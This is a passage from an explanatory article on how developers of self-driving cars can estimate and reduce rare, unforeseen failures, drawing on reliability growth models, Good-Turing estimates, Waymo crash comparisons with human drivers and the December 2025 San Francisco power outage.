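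The calculation can help engineers decide how widely to draw a class. Suppose they can repair classes of 100 types perfectly. Widening the classes to 200 types is worthwhile even if the success rate drops to 80%, because the interval rises from 2.7 million miles to 3.2 million. Widening them to 1,000 types is a mistake if the success rate drops to 50%, because the interval falls to 2.0 million miles.

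Isolated types impose a stricter limit. If they account for half of the danger, the share left is

½e^(−krT) + ½e^(−rT)

Perfect classes reduce the first term to zero. The second term barely changes, because the engineers are still repairing isolated types one by one, so the interval stays near 2.0 million miles. If isolated types account for a tenth of the danger, the interval can reach at most about 10 million miles. Even with perfect repairs, a developer who wants a car ten times safer therefore needs roughly nine-tenths of the danger to lie in classes that its engineers can recognise.

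### A worst case for any mixture of rates

Koopman's cases assign every type the same rate, which is convenient but unrealistic. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit on the failure rate of software that holds for any mixture of common and rare faults.

A fault with a rate of λ survives T miles with a probability of e^(−λT), so on average it adds λe^(−λT) to the failure rate afterwards. A common fault adds little because testing has almost certainly exposed it, and a very rare one adds little because it hardly ever strikes. The worst fault lies in between, at λ = 1/T, where testers expect to see it once. There it adds 1/(eT), with e ≈ 2.718. Summing over N faults gives

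R ≤ N / (eT)

For Koopman's first case, this guarantees an average of at least 27 million miles between surprises, far below the 22 billion that the exact formula gives. For the second, it guarantees only 27,000 miles, which is useless because the car started at a million. The failure rate reaches the limit only if every fault type has a rate of exactly 1/T, and those in the second case are 100 times rarer than that.

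Grouping fault types into classes of 100 lowers N to 1,000, and the limit becomes 2.7 million miles. This matches the table's third row, where each class has a rate of exactly 1/T. That row is therefore the worst result that 1,000 perfectly repaired classes can give after a billion miles, and any other mixture of common and rare classes would leave a safer car. The 2.7-million-mile limit no longer holds if there are also 50,000 isolated types, because each of them counts separately towards N.

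Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one fault leaves the others' rates unchanged, that the mix of inputs stays the same, and that engineers correct every fault as soon as it causes a failure. The second assumption is less realistic whenever a robotaxi company opens in a new city. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to jump when software enters unfamiliar conditions, as if testing had just begun, and the limit to apply again once the software has spent enough time in all of them. They also find that a bad repair has little effect on the long-run prediction, because the same limit applies to the new fault from the date of the repair. This is more reassuring over a billion miles than over the eleven weeks between Waymo's two school-bus releases.

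The theory was checked against an earlier experiment in which testers ran three programs side by side and corrected each fault they found. The programs contained 31 distinct faults, and most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. However, the number of faults was known only in hindsight, and nobody has a comparable count for surprises on public roads.

When diagnosis is poor and a fault has to cause d failures before engineers correct it, the limit rises to Nd/(eT). With 100 classes and a billion miles, needing five failures per class cuts the guaranteed interval from 27 million miles to 5.4 million. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider software with infinitely many infinitely small faults, where testing and correction never change the failure rate. Koopman's second case comes close to this over a billion miles, although with any finite number of faults, enough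 driving would eventually lower the rate.

### Why one sighting may not be enough

The rarity of dangerous events is a reason to expect d to be greater than one for a learned component. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that these events are so rare that they are hard to learn from even when the driving data includes some.

A network learns by averaging over many examples to estimate how to adjust its internal values. Suppose only a share ρ of the examples carry useful information about danger. The others contribute nothing on average, but each still adds random noise. Liu and Feng prove that if ordinary examples are as noisy as dangerous ones, the variance of the estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be without the ordinary examples' noise. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, a network with ρ = 10⁻⁶ would need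 at least a million times as many examples to make up for it. Equal noise is most plausible early in training, so this figure may be too high for a network that already drives well.

Liu and Feng's simplest remedy is to train only on the rare events. A fault class helps here because it supplies related examples that road driving has not produced. Liu and Feng argue that the network needs near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn what worked. For the debris class, engineers would include both runs in which the car lost its lidar and slowed down in time and runs in which it hit the cyclist.

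### Testing a class or driving more miles

Once engineers have grouped failures into fault classes, they can put their effort into testing those classes deliberately or into driving more miles and waiting for failures to appear. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) models this choice and finds that neither option is always better.

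Their basic measure is θ, the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its real driving. If scenarios of kind i make up a share wᵢ of that driving, and the car fails in a fraction θᵢ of them, then

θ = Σ wᵢθᵢ

Eliminating every failure in one kind of scenario lowers the overall failure rate θ by wᵢθᵢ, the scenario's share of all scenarios multiplied by its failure rate. Suppose that debris covers the sensors in one scenario in 10,000 and the car fails in 1% of those. Eliminating these failures prevents one failure per million scenarios. Estimating overall risk from test results therefore requires the shares wᵢ, which change with roads, seasons and service areas.

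To compare the two approaches, Zhao and colleagues imagine a car with a single group of failures, which random driving triggers with a probability of q per scenario. They assume that engineers who see one such failure remove the whole group without adding new faults. After t random scenarios, the expected probability of failure is

q(1 − q)^t

Deliberate testing divides the same t tests among n kinds of scenario. If a test of kind i exposes the failure with a probability of dᵢ, and engineers run tᵢ of them, the expected probability is

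q ∏(1 − dᵢ)^(tᵢ)

Invented numbers show that either method can do better. Suppose a team divides 100,000 tests equally among 100 kinds of scenario. This deliberate testing is almost certain to expose the debris failure, while 100,000 random scenarios have less than a 10% chance. Now suppose a different failure occurs in one in 100,000 scenarios that involve following another car, and that following makes up 30% of real driving. Deliberate testing has a 1% chance of exposing this failure, because it spends only 1,000 tests on following, while random scenarios have a 26% chance. In their example, deliberate testing is more likely to expose a failure only when that kind of scenario makes up less than 1/n of real driving, which is 1% with these numbers.

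If the same failure can happen in every kind of scenario, dividing the scenarios into kinds makes no difference by itself. Deliberate testing is then better than ordinary driving only if its tests are harder, so that each is more likely to expose the failure. Test teams do usually choose harder cases, which the equal-effort example leaves out.

Driving also has the advantage of finding common failures first. Zhao and colleagues cite Edward Adams, who studied large IBM software systems and found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Removing one "5-year bug" prevents as many failures as removing a thousand 5,000-year bugs. A team that measures progress by bugs fixed could therefore spend years on faults that rarely cause failures. Rare faults still matter if there are enough of them, or enough cars.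 In a fleet of 10,000 cars that ran continuously, a single 5,000-year bug would cause two failures a year.

Most deliberate testing happens in simulation, so the gain also depends on how closely simulated failures match real ones. In a worked example, Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%. An improved simulator runs 50,000 scenarios and gives a rate of 2.83%, plus or minus 0.15 percentage points. Allowing for a simulator error of up to 2 percentage points widens the range for the real car to 0.7% to 5.0%. The 500 road scenarios alone would have given about 1.8% to 5.0%, so the simulated runs did not lower the upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety.

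### Is the tail heavy?

The question mark on Koopman's slide matters because his second case assumes an extreme heavy tail, with no common types of surprise. A less extreme tail allows more progress. Suppose the same one surprise per million miles comes in equal parts from five groups of types. Each group has ten times as many types as the one before it, and each of its types occurs a tenth as often.

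| Each type appears once per | Number of types | Group's danger left after a billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million miles | 2 | Almost none |
| 100 million miles | 20 | 0.0045% |
| 1 billion miles | 200 | 37% |
| 10 billion miles | 2,000 | 90% |
| 100 billion miles | 20,000 | 99% |

If each type is repaired separately, without classes, a billion miles of driving finds only about 540 of the 22,222 types, but repairing them removes 55% of the danger because the common types are found first. This raises the interval to 2.2 million miles, and ten times as much driving raises it only to 3.9 million. On such a road, the early results of drive-fail-fix would look excellent, and a company could easily and wrongly expect improvement to continue at the same rate.

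Evidence from ordinary software supports a mixture like this over a single rate. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* cites earlier research suggesting that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates form a bell curve. The paper shows how a program's structure could produce such a distribution, and uses the distribution to derive a less pessimistic limit. But it covers only programming faults, and the variety of events on a street may not follow the same distribution.

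Koopman wrote in 2026 that the safety question was always whether developers could catch enough edge cases to live with the rest, not whether they could catch every one. He thinks they still can't, and that getting there could easily take another decade, if it is possible at all. The crash record is the best evidence against this view.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers across 56.7 million miles of driverless travel and eleven groups of crash types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers.

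That study is the company's own, but *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It took Waymo's crashes from federally required reports and human crashes from state police databases. The data covered 50 million Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 and 222 billion human miles, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the crashes that people would typically report to the police. They also had 81% fewer crashes with injuries and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes, according to Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

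The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* attributes this partly to the small sample. The overall result also depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes a person would have reported. Waymo must report very minor contacts that a human driver might ignore, and the institute counted only 22% of the 736 reported crashes as police-reportable. If the true share were twice as high, the overall reduction would shrink from 68% to about 36%.

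Insurance claims don't depend on that judgement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with only the latest generation of human-driven cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. This answers the common objection that robotaxis look good because people drive old cars without modern safety equipment.

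Police-reported crashes and insurance claims agree, so the results are hard to dismiss as an artefact of one data source. They suggest that a fleet can do well without handling every rare case. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, noted that human drivers can be drunk, tired or inattentive. A car that avoids those failings can have many new ones before its total crash rate exceeds theirs.

However, low crash rates do not show that the tail is light, because they measure the total danger and not how it is divided among types of surprise. Two fleets with the same crash rate could have very different prospects if one had a few common faults left to repair and the other had 100,000 rare ones. Waymo's recalls since 2024, for towed vehicles, poles, gates, school buses, floods and construction zones, look more like a long series of different surprises than one recurring fault. They are weak evidence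 of a heavy tail, since Waymo was also entering new cities and driving on freeways, where even a light tail would produce some new types of surprise.

Many surprises also never become crashes. Streetsblog points out that the IIHS study leaves out robotaxis that pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. Koopman's cases include unsafe surprises that don't end in a crash, so a company could lower its crash rate and still have many of the failures that worry him. The crash record also measures the cars and their remote assistants together.

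Averages can also hide concentrated danger. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a country in which autonomous cars cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children hit on school-zone crossings by speeding cars that ran red lights. He stresses that he doesn't expect this. The example shows that a lower total would not satisfy the public if one identifiable fault class caused most of the remaining deaths, or if the danger moved from passengers to pedestrians. Engineers may therefore have good reason to repair a school-bus class even when its contribution to θ is tiny.

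### What the data cannot yet show about deaths

Waymo's newest figures cover more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. According to EVwire, the company claims 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had on the same roads, or 45 fewer crashes. That implies about three such crashes, compared with the 48 predicted by the human benchmark. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 82% and 99% if the benchmark is right. The claim has not been peer reviewed, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

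Deaths are much rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so human drivers at the national average would cause two or three in 220 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 5% to 9% chance of driving that far without a death, so even a record of no deaths would fall slightly short of the usual 95% confidence standard for showing that a fleet is safer. The national average may also be the wrong benchmark, because it includes rural highways, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets only.

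The reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since many of the same collisions cause both, but it doesn't show how many fewer. Human drivers have a fairly stable ratio of deaths to serious injuries because they keep making the same mistakes at the same speeds, and a driverless car may make different ones. For example, a rare type of surprise on a freeway could add greatly to the death count while barely changing the injury count.

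More driving will help, and the miles now accumulate faster than they used to. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo could cover the 255 million death-free miles in Kane and colleagues' formula in a little over a year. To show that its cars cause at most half as many deaths, it would need about 510 million. Both figures hold only if the software stays the same, and Koopman warns that new equipment and new service areas can also make past miles less predictive.

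Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, examine when evidence from road testing might still hold after such changes. They argue that a constant failure rate can still be a reasonable first approximation if a simple, unchanging safety subsystem catches most of the learned software's mistakes. They reject extrapolating from how often human drivers have had to take over, because a falling trend in takeovers does not support a claim about safety.

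Using evidence from before road testing can also reduce the number of miles needed. An assessor might justify a limited statement about the car, such as 80% confidence that its failure rate is below some value, based on how engineers verified the safety subsystem. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the road data. The assessor can therefore count the earlier work without inventing the rest of the distribution.

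Some safety targets would still take too long to verify. If developers aim for one death per 10 billion miles, roughly 100 times better than human drivers, they would need about 30 billion miles without a death to show it with 95% confidence using conventional statistics. At Waymo's pace in spring 2026, driving that far would take more than 140 years.

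## Failure types never observed, and how to estimate what remains

The calculations of residual danger used an invented number of surprise types. A real developer does not know that number, because it includes types that no test car has encountered and no engineer has thought of. Developers can still estimate how often new types will turn up, but the estimate depends heavily on how they count.

### Observed, inferable and uninferred types

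Engineers have observed some surprise types, such as the plastic bag over the roof lidar. They could infer others from what they already know, such as wet leaves over the lidar and front camera together, but nobody has inferred the remaining types.

Forming a fault class lets engineers infer failure types they have not yet seen and add them to the test plan before they cause a crash. A type that nobody inferred is covered only by luck, when a repair made for another failure also happens to handle it. For example, a monitor that marks missing lidar data as "unknown" would also help when the cause is a material that nobody had listed.

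Nobody can give a current example of an uninferred type, because naming one means inferring it, but there are past examples. The designers of the Atlas F silo had not considered lowering a fuelled missile, and the developers of the robotaxi that hit an articulated bus may never have considered a vehicle that bends. Whether a type is uninferred also depends on whose inferences count, since a type that no software engineer has imagined may be obvious to a firefighter.

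### Why some types escape every class

Engineers build a class by varying the features of an observed case. The six features they varied for debris, such as its material and duration, all describe what a single car encounters. But a dust storm could blind every robotaxi in a district within minutes, and if each car correctly pulled over, together they could block a main road. Further tests of the six features would never reveal this, because each test contains only one autonomous car.

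Engineers can add the number of affected cars as a seventh feature, but the list may still be missing others. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) argues that no list can be complete, because anything physically possible can happen on a road. Any division of the world into things that matter to the car and things that do not will therefore be wrong somewhere. Engineers still have to make the division, because a specification must be finite.

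Road testing reveals failure types that nobody imagined, but a finite test misses many of the rare ones. New types also keep appearing. Marko and colleagues point to new traffic signs and rules as sources, and cars also encounter new surroundings whenever a company expands to another city. Software updates can add types too. Waymo says its August 2025 release introduced a new cause of its cars driving past school buses.

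This argument does not show that the remaining types are numerous or dangerous. A shuttle that runs at walking pace along one fenced route might have almost none. Marko and colleagues think designers can identify the relevant conditions on highways with high confidence, although they might overlook a cyclist riding there illegally. The researchers consider unknown situations much more likely in city traffic.

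*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* concludes that it is unclear whether anyone can ever show that engineers have found every edge case. Mathematical proof may not solve the problem, because a proof that a car will never hit a pedestrian depends on assumptions about how fast pedestrians move and what the sensors can detect, and an edge case can violate those assumptions.

### What hazard analysis and standards can add

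Engineers can form a fault class before any failure occurs by using hazard analysis to work out from the design what could go wrong. ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, organises this work around unknown hazardous scenarios, a category that engineers try to reduce until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen note that the standard provides for repeated experiments during this process, but is based on the assumption that engineers can make the specification complete enough before deployment.

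Engineers can look for sensor failures more systematically by starting from physics. ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based testing, supports this approach. A lidar pulse has to leave the sensor, cross the air, reflect off an object and return. At each stage, something could absorb, scatter, block or imitate it. By working through these stages, engineers can predict failures they have never seen, such as steam returning a false echo or a mirrored wall making a car appear where there is none.

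Listing everything that can happen to a pulse of light is a strong answer to the claim that engineers can generalise only from past failures. The possibilities are limited, so the list might be nearly complete. But it would cover only problems with the signal. The early perception system that had trouble with people in yellow clothing received good light from them, and it failed because of what it had learned to do with the image.

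UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, contains long lists of prompts about unusual conditions in the operational design domain. These lists can help a team infer more failure types from situations that other people have met or imagined, but they do not cover types that nobody has thought of.

### Searching for failures in simulation

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that an independent assessor could run without knowing how the car works. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving exam, with set scenarios such as another car cutting in. The Driving Intelligence Test looks for failures that nobody specified in advance by putting the car into simulated traffic, where a computer can try combinations of circumstances that no engineer would have chosen.

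The researchers build this traffic from recordings of real driving. They use x to describe one stretch of it, including the vehicles' positions, speeds and headings and the actions of the surrounding vehicles. If P(x) is the probability of that traffic on real roads and A is a crash, the crash rate is the average over all the traffic the car might meet:

P(A) = E₍ₓ∼P₎[P(A | x)]

Ordinary traffic produces so few crashes that estimating this average directly would take too long. The simulator therefore uses a more dangerous distribution of traffic, q, and corrects for the difference, a technique known as importance sampling:

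P(A) = E₍ₓ∼q₎[P(A | x) × P(x) / q(x)]

For example, if the simulator makes a reckless manoeuvre 1,000 times as common as it is on real roads, each resulting crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. The estimate remains correct on average but requires far fewer simulated miles.

This simulated test can find failures that nobody had inferred, because no engineer scripts the sequence of events. For example, the car might brake so hard to avoid one vehicle that another hits it from behind, after a series of lane changes that no test designer would have thought to combine.

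The equations also show that increasing the frequency of dangerous traffic will not produce an event to which the model gives zero probability. Liu and colleagues define x as a description of vehicles and their movements, so it has no entry for a plastic bag on the lidar or for whether the traffic lights have power. Engineers could add entries only for conditions they had already thought of.

Recorded traffic has another gap, which Koopman calls the human filter. He imagines an automatic braking system that has trouble with obstacles on tight curves. If people habitually slow down for such curves, recordings of their driving may not show the problem. An autonomous car that takes the curves faster would then encounter the problem without warning.

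Liu and colleagues also challenge the focus on rare events. They cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and conclude that testers should check ordinary driving as carefully as rare events. This is good advice for preventing crashes, but the figure excludes failures in which cars stop and block the road without crashing, and a scene that looks ordinary to a person may still be unlike anything in the car's training data.

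### Whether learned models can handle novelty unaided

A well-trained network may not need anyone to list the situations it will meet. No two street scenes are identical, so any network that works on public roads must already generalise to some extent. Waymo's low crash rates are the best evidence for this, since they would be hard to explain if its cars failed in every situation missing from their training data. But the rates also reflect ordinary driving and help from remote assistants, so they do not show how well the software handles unfamiliar situations alone.

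Less encouragingly, Zhang and colleagues found that BEVFusion could not fall back on its working cameras when its lidar data disappeared, although a person could easily have found the cars in the images.

Liu and colleagues consider end-to-end models especially unpredictable because nobody can see why they make their decisions, but they do not compare these models with other designs in novel situations. A convincing comparison would use situations known to be absent from the training data. Outsiders would need the developer's help to run it, because they cannot check what data a company used to train its network.

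Even a car that copes well with an unfamiliar situation may belong to a fleet that does not.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

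According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars already had a procedure for dark traffic signals. They treat the junction as a four-way stop and occasionally ask a remote assistant for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog of requests formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages.

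During San Francisco's December power outage, just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm and stopped 1,593 times, or about twice per car, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stop lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. It also says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

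Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with the company when the 5G network failed, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also mentions failed mobile networks. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises the possibility that the assistants did reply but the cars could not accept any of their recommendations.

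Each diagnosis would give a different fault class. If the backlog was to blame, the class should cover anything that makes many cars ask for help at once, such as a flood or an earthquake. If the cars lost contact, it should include events that disconnect even one car. Waymo announced a software update that tells its cars about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests in the next power cut, but it would not help if something else caused the surge. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures, which could help more widely.

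The journalist Junko Yoshida reports in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that Koopman regards stopping correctly at one dead traffic light as the minimum. Coping when every light goes out is harder. If 98% of the cars in a fleet of 1,000 can cope, 20 still get stuck in the middle of an emergency. Human drivers react to a strange situation in different ways, but cars with the same software tend to react alike, so the whole fleet can suffer a common-cause failure.

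Testing one car at one dark signal would not have exposed this problem, even in 7,000 separate repetitions. Varying the junction size, weather and traffic would not have exposed it either, because it depended on how many cars needed an answer at once. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is another failure that requires more than one car.

### Unforeseeable or merely unforeseen

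In their 2019 passage on edge cases, Koopman, Kane and Black warned that exceptional events do not strike the cars in a fleet independently. They gave four kinds of example:

- timekeeping events, such as a leap second
- extreme weather, such as flooding or wildfires
- unfamiliar-looking pedestrians on holidays
- coordinated attacks on a security weakness

The list, offered as a few simple illustrations of correlated events, does not include power cuts. But an engineer who applied the same principle to dark traffic lights could have predicted much of what happened in San Francisco.

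Others came closer to anticipating the conditions in San Francisco. In 2024, Koopman and Widen described robotaxis stranded after a concert overloaded the phone network, and asked what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or the power to traffic signals. Smith recalls that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended planning for such emergencies. He and Matt Wansley had also called for plans that allowed for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. He describes the San Francisco conditions as "unusual – but still foreseeable".

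The power cut was therefore foreseeable, so it is poor evidence that some failure types are beyond anyone's imagination. It does suggest that a company can fail to prepare for a type even after outsiders have described it in print. Waymo may have judged a citywide outage too unlikely, or assumed that a method that had worked in smaller outages would work in a large one, but it did not explain this in its public account. In either case, consulting more people would have helped more than collecting more miles.

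The 2019 list has since had a mixed record. It included flooding, and Campbell reported that flooded streets stopped several Waymos in San Francisco in November 2026. It also included holidays, because of how pedestrians dress, but the trouble on 4 July 2026 had a different cause. Traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymos in the city's Presidio district, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing, and one drove over a lit firework with passengers inside. An engineer who had tested only costumes would not have prepared for these failures.

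Koopman suggests holding a full-scale emergency drill in San Francisco. He told Yoshida that American airports have to hold one every three years, with volunteers playing the injured. He said a trial run is the only way to find out whether planners have missed an assumption. For example, an airport might discover that it has the wrong phone number for a hospital. During the power cut, city staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. A realistic drill would have had a good chance of exposing that problem.

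Drills can reveal some failure types that nobody has inferred, because the organisers have to choose which disaster to rehearse but do not have to predict everything that will go wrong during it. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should also widen the fault class, by requiring a company that has mishandled a blackout to prove that it can handle an earthquake.

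### Counting surprises

In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman recommends that developers track the surprise arrival rate, the number of surprises in a given amount of driving. If test cars meet one every hour, the developer should expect about one an hour in the early days of deployment.

This rate differs from the number of disengagements, which occur when a safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. A disengagement may come from a coding error or some other known kind of fault, so somebody has to investigate each incident and count only the surprises. The developer also has to look for surprises that did no harm, such as near misses and odd behaviour on an empty street, because ignoring them makes the rate look lower than it is.

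If a fleet has driven 100,000 hours without a surprise, its developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of surprises is below one per 33,000 hours, provided that conditions stay the same and somebody would have noticed a surprise. A rising rate is harder to interpret, because the software may have become worse or the world may have changed.

The arrival rate includes repeats of types that engineers already know. To learn about unobserved types, they need to know what share of future surprises will be of new types.

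### The Good-Turing estimate

The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited its basic idea to Alan Turing. It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If a fleet has recorded n surprises, and f₁ types have appeared once, then

chance that the next surprise is a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose test cars meet 200 surprises in 10 million miles, and 60 types of surprise appear only once. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is about 60/200, or 30%. Surprises occur every 50,000 miles on average, so a new type should appear about every 167,000 miles.

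The method works because types that have appeared once are evidence of others that are just as rare but happen not to have appeared yet. Suppose type i occurs at random at a rate of λᵢ per mile. After T miles, the average rate at which new types arrive is

U = Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢT)

The expected number of types that have appeared exactly once is

E[f₁] = Σ λᵢT e^(−λᵢT) = T × U

Dividing f₁ by T therefore estimates the rate at which new types appear, even though the developer doesn't know how many types exist or how common each one is. In Koopman's case of 100,000 very rare types, about 990 would appear exactly once in a billion miles, so the developer would correctly estimate one new type every 1.01 million miles.

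The result is only an estimate. If 20 other types appeared exactly twice in the example with 200 surprises, the 95% range for the chance of a new type would be roughly 20% to 40%.

With f₂ for the number of types that appeared twice, a related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives an approximate minimum for the number of types not yet seen:

f₁² / (2f₂) = 60² / 40 = 90

The true number could be far larger, because a fleet might contain thousands of extremely rare failure types that add almost nothing to either count. Engineers can therefore estimate how often new types will appear more reliably than how many types exist.

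Both formulas also depend on how broadly the engineers define a type. Suppose another team describes the same 200 surprises more broadly, so that "wet leaves on the lidar" and "cardboard on the lidar" both become "debris on the lidar". If only 12 types now appear once, the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new type falls from 30% to 6%, and the expected distance to a new type rises from 167,000 to 833,000 miles, even though the car is the same.

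Both teams calculated correctly. With the broader types, a future blockage by packed snow would count as a known type, so the lower estimate is reassuring only if the car can already handle packed snow. Engineers would need to have repaired the whole class and tested the repair on materials they held out. Otherwise, the estimate is lower only because new types are counted as old ones. A careful developer would set the definitions before counting and publish the estimates for both narrow and broad types.

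### Reliability growth models

The Good-Turing estimate describes how often new types appear now. Engineers can fit a curve to past discoveries to predict how that rate will change with further driving. Software developers have done this for decades with reliability growth models. Koopman recommends borrowing from their work, but warns that each model has significant assumptions and limits.

The choice of model can matter more than the data. Suppose the fleet's 200 surprises belong to 100 types, of which 64 first appeared in the first five million miles and 36 in the next five million. One common model assumes that there is a fixed number of types, a, which all occur at the same rate, b:

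m(T) = a(1 − e^(−bT))

Here m(T) is the number of types found after T miles. Another assumes that new types keep appearing more and more slowly but never run out:

m(T) = c ln(1 + dT)

Engineers can choose the constants so that each curve passes through 64 failure types at five million miles and 100 at ten million. The two models then give similar figures for the miles already driven but different predictions for later mileage.

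| | Fixed number of types | New types never run out |
|---|---|---|
| Types found after 10 million miles | 100 | 100 |
| Miles per new type at that point | 188,000 | 171,000 |
| Types found after 100 million miles | 146 | 267 |
| Miles per new type at that point | 5.9 billion | 1.2 million |

After 100 million miles, the predictions differ by a factor of nearly 5,000. The two observations are not enough to determine which curve is right. More detailed data would help, but even a close fit over ten million miles is weak evidence about failure types that occur once in a billion miles. If surprises have a heavy tail, the predictions of the model with a fixed number of equally common types will be far too optimistic.

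### When the assumptions fail

The Good-Turing estimate depends on how often failure types repeat, and drive-fail-fix prevents most repeats. If engineers repair each type after it first appears and the car never fails that way again, nearly every type in the log will have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new type will then be close to 100%, however safe the car has become. To avoid this, engineers have to keep recording the triggering situations after the car can handle them. They could also run the old software on new recordings and count the failures it would have had.

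Correlated events distort the count in the other direction. Suppose the San Francisco power cut affected the example fleet, and the developer recorded each of the 1,593 stoppages as a separate surprise. The log would then contain 1,793 surprises, with 60 types still appearing once. The estimated chance that the next surprise is new would fall from 30% to about 3%, wrongly suggesting that the engineers had found nearly every type. Recording the power cut as one event keeps the estimate at 30%.

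The estimate also assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, which may no longer be true after a company enters a new city or makes a major software change. Even on streets it already knows, a company that expands from 20 robotaxis to 800 may meet new types of failure. For example, 20 robotaxis could pass dark signals for years without creating a serious backlog.

None of these estimates accounts for harm. A car that stops unnecessarily for a drifting bag and a car that drives into floodwater each count as one surprise. Engineers can count dangerous surprises separately, but because there are fewer of them, the estimates will be less precise.

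Developers can correct some of these errors by continuing to collect evidence after deployment. Under UL 4600, a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe in a particular environment. The standard also provides for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim in that argument is no longer true. A company that relies on remote confirmation could track the longest time any car waits for an answer. If the wait grew during small outages, engineers would have a warning before a large one.

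*Missing Rare Events* suggests a similar argument for cars that still have unknown edge cases. The developer would monitor unusual situations aggressively and respond to near misses before a similar event caused a serious loss. Marko and colleagues describe how much work this involves. Engineers have to find the relevant events in enormous amounts of data, identify the affected vehicles and software versions, and test the repair for side effects. In the meantime, the cars must fall back to a safe state or avoid the faulty function where it could be dangerous.

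This kind of feedback depends on enough time passing between the first warning and the serious loss. A rare fault that affects one car at a time may allow weeks. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars handled the early stage of the outage without much trouble, but by the evening they were blocking junctions across the city.

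## Handling a failure nobody anticipated while driving

When a car meets a situation outside every fault class, nobody has written a test for it or trained the car to respond to it, so the people nearby depend on general protections. The car has to detect that something is wrong, reach a safer state, and get useful help if it cannot continue alone. Detection is especially difficult because the confidence scores of learned components are often highest where they are least justified.

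### Inputs unlike the training data

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike a learned component's training data. Koopman illustrates this with a chart that has two clusters of training data, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. Point A lies between the clusters and might be a damp road after the rain has stopped, which the software may arbitrarily treat as fully dry or fully wet. Point B lies far outside both clusters and might be a frozen or flooded road, to which the software has no basis for any response.

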